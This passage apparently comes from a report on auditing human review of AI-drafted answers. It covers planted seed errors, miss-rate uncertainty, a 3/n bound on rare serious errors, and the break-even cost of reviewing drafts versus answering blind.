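One week's miss rate is too uncertain to act on. If the next three weeks gave similar results, the range for all four weeks would narrow to about 41–57%. If reviewers still missed fewer seeds than real errors, the team should plant seeds that are harder to spot. Each reviewer sees only five seeds a week, so it would take 20 weeks to collect the 100 or so per person that the airport needed for even a rough comparison of its screeners.

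The team should also report errors by severity and record how long each one went unnoticed, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes for AI companies' research. The weekly sample is too small to rule out rare but serious errors. Even if none of the 400 unchanged answers contained a serious error, by the 3/*q* rule, the rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or about 72 serious errors a week. If some questions matter much more than others, the team should sample those more heavily.

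If answering a question takes four minutes and reviewing a draft takes one, the 500 blind answers add about 33 hours to 167 hours of reviewing, plus the time needed to settle differences. The team also learns how often people are wrong without a draft. Suppose that rate is 2.4%, against 3.4% after review. Reviewing drafts then saves 300 minutes per 100 answers but leaves one more error. By Lijo's measure, the break-even defect cost, drafts are worth using only if fixing that extra error takes less than five hours.
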